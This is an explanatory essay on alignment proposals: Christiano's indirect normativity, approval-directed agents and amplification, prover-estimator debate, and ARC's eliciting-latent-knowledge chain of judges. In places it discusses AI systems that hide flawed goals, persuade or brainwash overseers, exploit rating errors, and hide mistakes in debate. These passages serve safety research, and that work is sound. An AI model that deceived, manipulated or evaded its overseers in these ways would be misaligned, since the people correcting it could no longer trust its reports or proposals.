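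Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. To an altruist, the novel looks like brainwashing beforehand but would seem like a revelation after reading it. Should the altruist's ideal self have read it? Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors but can't explain why to the present Carlsmith. This being says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith isn't sure there is any fact about whether, relative to him, the being is right.

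Using someone's present attitudes to choose how to idealize that person may carry any flaws in those attitudes into the result. Using the person's idealized attitudes instead is circular. Carlsmith concludes that people can choose to treat a hypothetical self as an authority but don't have to. On that view, whoever picks the person, the room and the rules for Christiano's definition also partly chooses the values.

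Perhaps it would be fine for the deliberation to have many possible outcomes. One LessWrong commenter imagined a thousand copies of Christiano living comfortably together and discussing what an AI should do, with the AI acting only when a large supermajority agreed on a plan. The commenter accepted that small changes to the setup could lead to quite different futures, but would still be happy with a random one as long as someone ran the process honestly. There seems to be no reason why a good future must be the only possible one. But this reply works only if nearly all honest runs turn out well, and Ana's example gives no assurance that they would. Another commenter suggested stopping early, guessing that people's views would move in a fairly consistent direction at first, even if they never settled on a single end point.

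Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, discusses the same problem for AIs that do the reflecting themselves. He is a pseudonymous blogger who was visiting the research organisation Forethought. He wants such AIs to eventually make most high-stakes decisions, but calls it "potentially disastrous" to hand over power after arbitrary reflection. He would first want strong evidence that the AIs are good at philosophy, and a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. He suggests that governments could also require AIs from different companies to agree on a plan, and that an early handover should be reversible.

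Agreement between AIs is a useful test for path dependence because it compares reflections that started in different places. It would be weaker evidence if the companies had trained their AIs on similar material. The essay also approves of the ideals Anthropic has set out for its model Claude, which allow for the possibility that reflection doesn't converge. Anthropic hopes that Claude will follow a true universal ethics if there is one, and otherwise a "basin of consensus" that humanity's moral traditions would grow into. If there is neither, Claude should follow the ideals in Anthropic's own document, as people committed to them would refine them.

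### No feedback

Most of these precautions involve watching what an AI does and correcting it. Jessica Taylor argued that researchers couldn't check a procedure for extracting someone's values this way, because nobody could tell if it was wrong. She was replying to a plan of Kosoy's to infer values from behaviour, which she said would require researchers to solve cognitive science on the first try. Short-term predictions about people are safer, since researchers can test them. Kosoy agreed that testing the procedure would be very hard. She suggested checking how the extracted values rank some formally described scenarios, but acknowledged that this would work only for simple ones.

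An undetected mistake in the definition of U is much more dangerous when an AI maximizes U. Suppose the AI can choose among a million plans, and U scores all but one of them almost exactly right. The remaining plan would be catastrophic, but the mistake gives it the highest score. Researchers who examined a thousand plans at random would have a 99.9 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. Picking a plan at random would almost certainly be safe, but an AI that maximizes U would pick the catastrophic one.

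## Christiano's move to approval-directed agents and amplification

Christiano's later proposals give the AI much less to maximize. Instead of scoring the whole future, an approval-directed agent looks for actions that a person would rate highly after thinking about them. He explained the idea in Arbital's *Approval directed agents* with an AI called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating $r(a)$ that Hugh would give to each possible action $a$ if he considered it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

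$$a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[r(a)]$$

Hugh doesn't actually have to rate anything, so he can oversee many agents at once. The definition can also assume he has more time than real decisions allow, along with powerful computers and assistants. But Arthur does only what looks good to Hugh, so in chess it would play the moves Hugh considers good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano's remedy was to have Hugh rate smaller steps, such as which line of play to explore next. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second, and Hugh would approve of each after careful thought, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.

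About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano explained why judging an action takes less reflection than judging a future. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer doesn't need to know where the diamond is, only which box is more likely to contain it given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think. Judging a future that spans billions of years might take wisdom that nobody has yet. To judge an action, the overseer needs to know what the AI knows, "and nothing more". (That is still a lot if the AI knows far more than any person.)

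The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is in fact better and 0 to the other. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives 0.995 to turning back, whether or not the bridge is safe, Arthur turns back. Hugh could also refuse to give crossing a high rating unless Arthur knows the bridge is safe. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both.

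### Why he wanted less reflection

Christiano had come to worry that a person who reflected for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. He thought this problem was particularly severe for his own 2012 definition, which involved a "truly outlandish process of reflection". A person who reflects for a few hours at a desk under normal conditions has much less time to change in such ways, and an AI can predict the result more easily.

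Approval-direction also locks in fewer choices. An AI with a fixed goal may be unable to correct a bad prior, a bad decision theory or a bad attitude to infinite quantities. An approval-directed AI will change its own reasoning, or even who oversees it, if its current overseer would approve. It should also accept being switched off. Christiano considered an AI that wonders whether to take its user's brain apart to learn what the user wants, and remarked that it is easy to see that the user would object.

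Christiano expected approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully" when something went wrong. If the overseer, Hugh, rated actions carelessly out of apathy, the agent, Arthur, would behave carelessly too, and people would soon notice. An AI with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem.

That is plausible for careless mistakes, but others are worse. While searching for the highest-rated action, Arthur could find one that Hugh would rate highly by mistake, much as an AI that maximizes U would find a flaw in U. Christiano proposed making the search itself approval-directed. Hugh wouldn't approve of looking for actions that exploit his errors, so Arthur wouldn't look for them. Christiano thought the most important question to study next was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent this way without goal-directed behaviour appearing inside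 it.

Kosoy thought that optimizing for approval would reward persuasion, as in Armstrong's marketing worlds. She considered this less dangerous than giving an AI goals about the physical world, because it gives the AI no incentive to take over, but feared it might produce a "hyper-efficient memetic virus". Christiano conceded much of this for systems that learn from real ratings. Just looking at the AI's proposals might distort an overseer's judgment, and some researchers considered that reason enough to reject the approach.

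The worry has some experimental support. DeepLearning.AI's *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* describes work by Batu El and James Zou at Stanford, who simulated competition in sales, elections and social media. They found that tuning language models to win purchases, votes or engagement harmed the models' alignment with social values. Hugh would think for hours before rating an action, so he should be harder to fool than someone scrolling through posts, but Arthur would also be better at fooling people.

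### How would the AI know who Hugh is?

The 2012 definition had to pick out a person using mathematics alone, which Christiano now treated as the hard extreme. In his easy case, the designers have a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. They ask it how Hugh would rate an action on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. To use a wiser overseer, they only have to change the description.

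Language models now come close to providing the easy case, because a designer can describe Hugh in English without worrying that the shortest program matching his behaviour is a simulated universe. The appeal to humanity's moral traditions in Anthropic's ideals for Claude is indirect normativity written in ordinary language, and it relies on the same convenience. A model's fluent prediction can still be wrong, and researchers can test only short-term predictions.

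Christiano was less comfortable with a system that learns what approval means only from examples of Hugh's ratings. The simplest explanation of those examples might be a program that mimics Hugh to influence Arthur later, which is the malign-prior problem again.

### Considered judgment

A few hours of unaided thought won't settle a hard question. Christiano therefore looked for a way to build very good answers out of short periods of work. Suppose a person has a few days to answer a question, and can put any other questions to an oracle $J$, which replies immediately. Let $R[J]$ be the function that gives the person's answers when they have $J$ to help them. Christiano said that $J$ reflects the person's considered judgment if

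$$J = R[J]$$

In other words, after consulting $J$ as much as they like, the person gives the same answers $J$ would give. Such a $J$ is called a fixed point, because applying $R$ leaves it unchanged. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists if $J$ may answer randomly.

For instance, to find out whether White can force a win from a chess position, the person asks $J$ about every position White could reach in one move. If White can force a win from any of them, the answer is yes. The person judges finished games directly. As long as the questions always lead towards finished games, the answers are correct all the way back to the original position, although nobody has looked more than one move ahead.

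Christiano proposed approximating $J$ with a powerful prediction algorithm, which predicts the next answer from a log of earlier questions and answers. It usually answers alone, but 1 percent of the time the person works through a question, consulting the algorithm, and adds the answer to the log. If the predictions are perfect, the algorithm's answers are the ones the person would reach with its help, so $J = R[J]$.

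An algorithm trained on randomly generated questions could answer 99.999 percent of them correctly and still be useless, because nearly all random questions are gibberish. To avoid this, Christiano proposed having the algorithm generate its own training questions by predicting what the person would ask while working on a problem.

Some fixed points are bad. Suppose there is a message so harmful that anyone who reads it answers every question by repeating it. If $J$ always returns that message, so does the person, and the equation holds. Circular questions cause a milder problem. If the person calls each of two chess positions a win whenever the other is one, the equation holds whether $J$ returns "win" for both or for neither. Christiano thought the harmful message was unlikely, since people can answer some questions without consulting $J$. He hoped that they could catch subtler problems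 by checking their reasoning in great detail.

Consistency also doesn't make anyone wise. A four-year-old with access to their own considered judgment would still say foolish things about political economy. Christiano thought there was a good chance that adults are different, because they know to ask questions like "How should I approach this problem?"

### Amplification

Amplification replaces the perfect oracle with an AI that starts out knowing nothing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called the person $H$ and the AI $X$, and wrote $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the person working with several copies of the AI. Four processes run at the same time:

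1. $H$ receives a question, asks $X$ a series of smaller questions, and combines the replies into an answer.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns to imitate the way $H$ chooses the smaller questions and combines the replies.
3. $H'$ takes over from $H$ and, with the help of $X$, answers many more questions.
4. $X$ learns to give those answers directly, without breaking the questions down.

At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ gets no help and can answer only easy questions. Once $X$ has learned to answer those, $H$ can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which $X$ then learns too. If each question breaks into three and this continues for ten levels, the bottom level has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ questions, so $X$ eventually approximates the work of a very large team.

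The person's values enter through how they combine the replies. In the paper's example, $H$ compares two designs for a transit system. Copies of $X$ estimate the costs and work out which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. $H$ then decides how much the costs and the poor service matter. $X$ is supposed to learn what counts as a good design while it learns to evaluate designs, without anyone writing down a utility function.

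The experiments were much simpler than this. One of the five tasks used a permutation $\sigma$, a rule that rearranges 64 items, and asked where an item ends up after many applications. Forty applications are the same as twenty followed by another twenty:

$$\sigma^{40}(x) = \sigma^{20}(\sigma^{20}(x))$$

So the question about forty becomes two questions about twenty, and each of those becomes two about ten. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network. $X$ learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to whatever broke down the questions.

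The experiments used a hand-written algorithm instead of a person to break down problems, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, the results don't show whether people can break down interesting real problems. They do show that training can remain stable when the AI learns from answers it helped produce.

### Does the new approach escape the objections?

It best answers the objection that nobody could run the deliberation. People can spend a week consulting AI assistants, and researchers can train on the results. In Christiano's words, this took the approach from "very speculative" to "something we could literally build today". It also weakens Wei Dai's objection about abstract goals, because the AI gets feedback on its predictions. But Christiano left open whether such limited reflection could inform people well enough to judge what the AI proposes.

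The approach also removes the simulated communities that might last for aeons, but some worries about simulated people remain. Suppose Arthur makes a billion decisions a second and faithfully simulates Hugh for three hours to predict his view of each one. That would create about 340,000 years of experience every second. Arthur would have little reason to do this if predictions that took less computation worked nearly as well, and they probably would for only a few hours of thought.

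Path dependence remains, but much of it now comes from events that actually happen. Hugh's early ratings shape the assistants that go on to advise him, and their advice shapes his later ratings. Christiano expected the process to converge on the intended result if simple overseers approved of more powerful ones and could recognize genuine improvements. These are strong assumptions, because an overseer who has picked up bad standards may approve of the wrong changes. But people can watch this happening and change course, which they can't do with a deliberation that exists only in a definition.

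Errors are a serious problem for amplification because each answer depends on many others. If all 59,049 answers at the bottom level have to be right, an error rate of one in a million gives a 94 percent chance of success, but an error rate of one in ten thousand gives only 0.3 percent. (This treats errors as independent and supposes that nobody corrects them.)

A dishonest AI could also hide an error on purpose. This is a known problem in debate, a related method in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Suppose one AI claims that a very large number is prime, although a quick test shows that it isn't. The AI divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of those claims must be false, but neither AI can find out which without factoring the number, and neither may be able to do that.

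Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the false claim. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and is rewarded only if it correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If there are ten ranges and neither AI knows which contains the factor, the estimator can give each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover will usually pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the error again in the next round, the estimate is off by about 1 point, so the prover gains very little.

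They proved that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can win on average against a dishonest prover. But an honest prover is guaranteed to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing, for some modest number $\rho$. Their July 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition of stability. If two thirds of studies say a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. For an argument with a hundred steps that must all hold, $\rho$ is 100.

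This is real progress on hidden errors, but the method has limitations. An honest prover can count on a reward of $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for an argument with $d$ levels. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the final round alone can give a reward of up to 1. The method also rejects correct arguments that are too delicate, such as a long philosophical proof in which every premise matters. Since the last round relies on human judgment, it can't correct a mistake that the humans share.

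### Keeping approval without amplification

Some critics much prefer one half of Christiano's programme to the other. Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, saw approval-direction as a possible solution to the "hard problem of wireheading", in which an AI manipulates people instead of doing what they want. An AI that plans to maximize future approval may decide to brainwash its overseer, whereas one that judges each action by the overseer's present opinion would give brainwashing a low rating. Demski pointed to the difficulty of trusting the learned model of the overseer and of competing with AIs that plan ahead.

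Steven Byrnes restated these difficulties in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). People can't inspect billions of plans, so the AI needs a learned substitute for the overseer, which may come to differ from the real one. And if the AI is inventing new technology, neither the overseer nor a faithful imitation may understand what it is proposing. Byrnes doubts that amplification would ever produce an AI powerful enough to matter much. One reader replied that GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open mathematics problem, so Byrnes might be underestimating such methods. AI systems have since solved much more famous problems. This makes it harder to argue that AI built mainly by training language models will remain limited, but it doesn't show that amplification would work.

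Byrnes would still like to keep approval-direction, because he thinks something similar happens in people. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by pretending to be honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it, which is a reason to reject it. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI might have a similar motive, but he says he doesn't know whether this leads to a safe design. People's heroes sometimes approve of terrible things, and a reader asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. Demski has the same worry about the learned overseer.

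### Indirect normativity through future people

Christiano never gave up on indirect normativity, and he presented approval-direction as a practical way towards it, starting with simple overseers and improving them along with the AI. In 2021 he returned to defining utility directly in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from his Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report is mainly about how to get an AI to tell people what it knows, for example that a thief has swapped a diamond for a fake when the security camera shows nothing wrong. It recommends pushing debate and amplification as far as possible to improve people's understanding.

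If researchers solve that problem, a person can ask the AI what would happen to them over the next 24 hours under various plans, and judge the results. They can also choose whom they trust to judge what happens after that. By default this is their own slightly older self, but they might prefer someone wiser. That person chooses a successor in the same way, and so on. After many steps, the later judges may understand enough to evaluate the distant future, and the first person's utility is based on their judgment.

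These people live fairly ordinary lives under the AI's protection, so no one has to reflect for aeons in a box. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a researcher working on the plan said that alignment isn't a substitute for people deciding how to reflect and what they value. An AI should give them the time and safety to do so and keep their options open.

A long chain can still go wrong gradually. If each daily handover had a one in a thousand chance of passing the decision to someone with worse judgment, and nobody corrected these mistakes, a ten-year chain would have less than a 3 percent chance of avoiding them all. In practice, people could notice some of the mistakes, but a successor with worse judgment is less likely to notice them.

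Wei Dai objected that the chain might lead to people in futures that the AI considers very unlikely. An AI can gain power by predicting likely futures well, so it might still be bad at predicting those people. He also asked how anyone would learn what these people think the first person should do, since they would be busy with their own lives. Putting copies of them in a virtual room and asking would recreate the strange situation that Christiano wanted to avoid.

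Christiano replied that the people in the chain should closely resemble people who will really exist, and that each would only need to say what they want for their own future. But he didn't think the strongest form of the plan could work. Some of these people might realize that something in their past had gone badly wrong. If they said so, the AI would choose a different future, in which they would never exist, so they might prefer to say that all was well.
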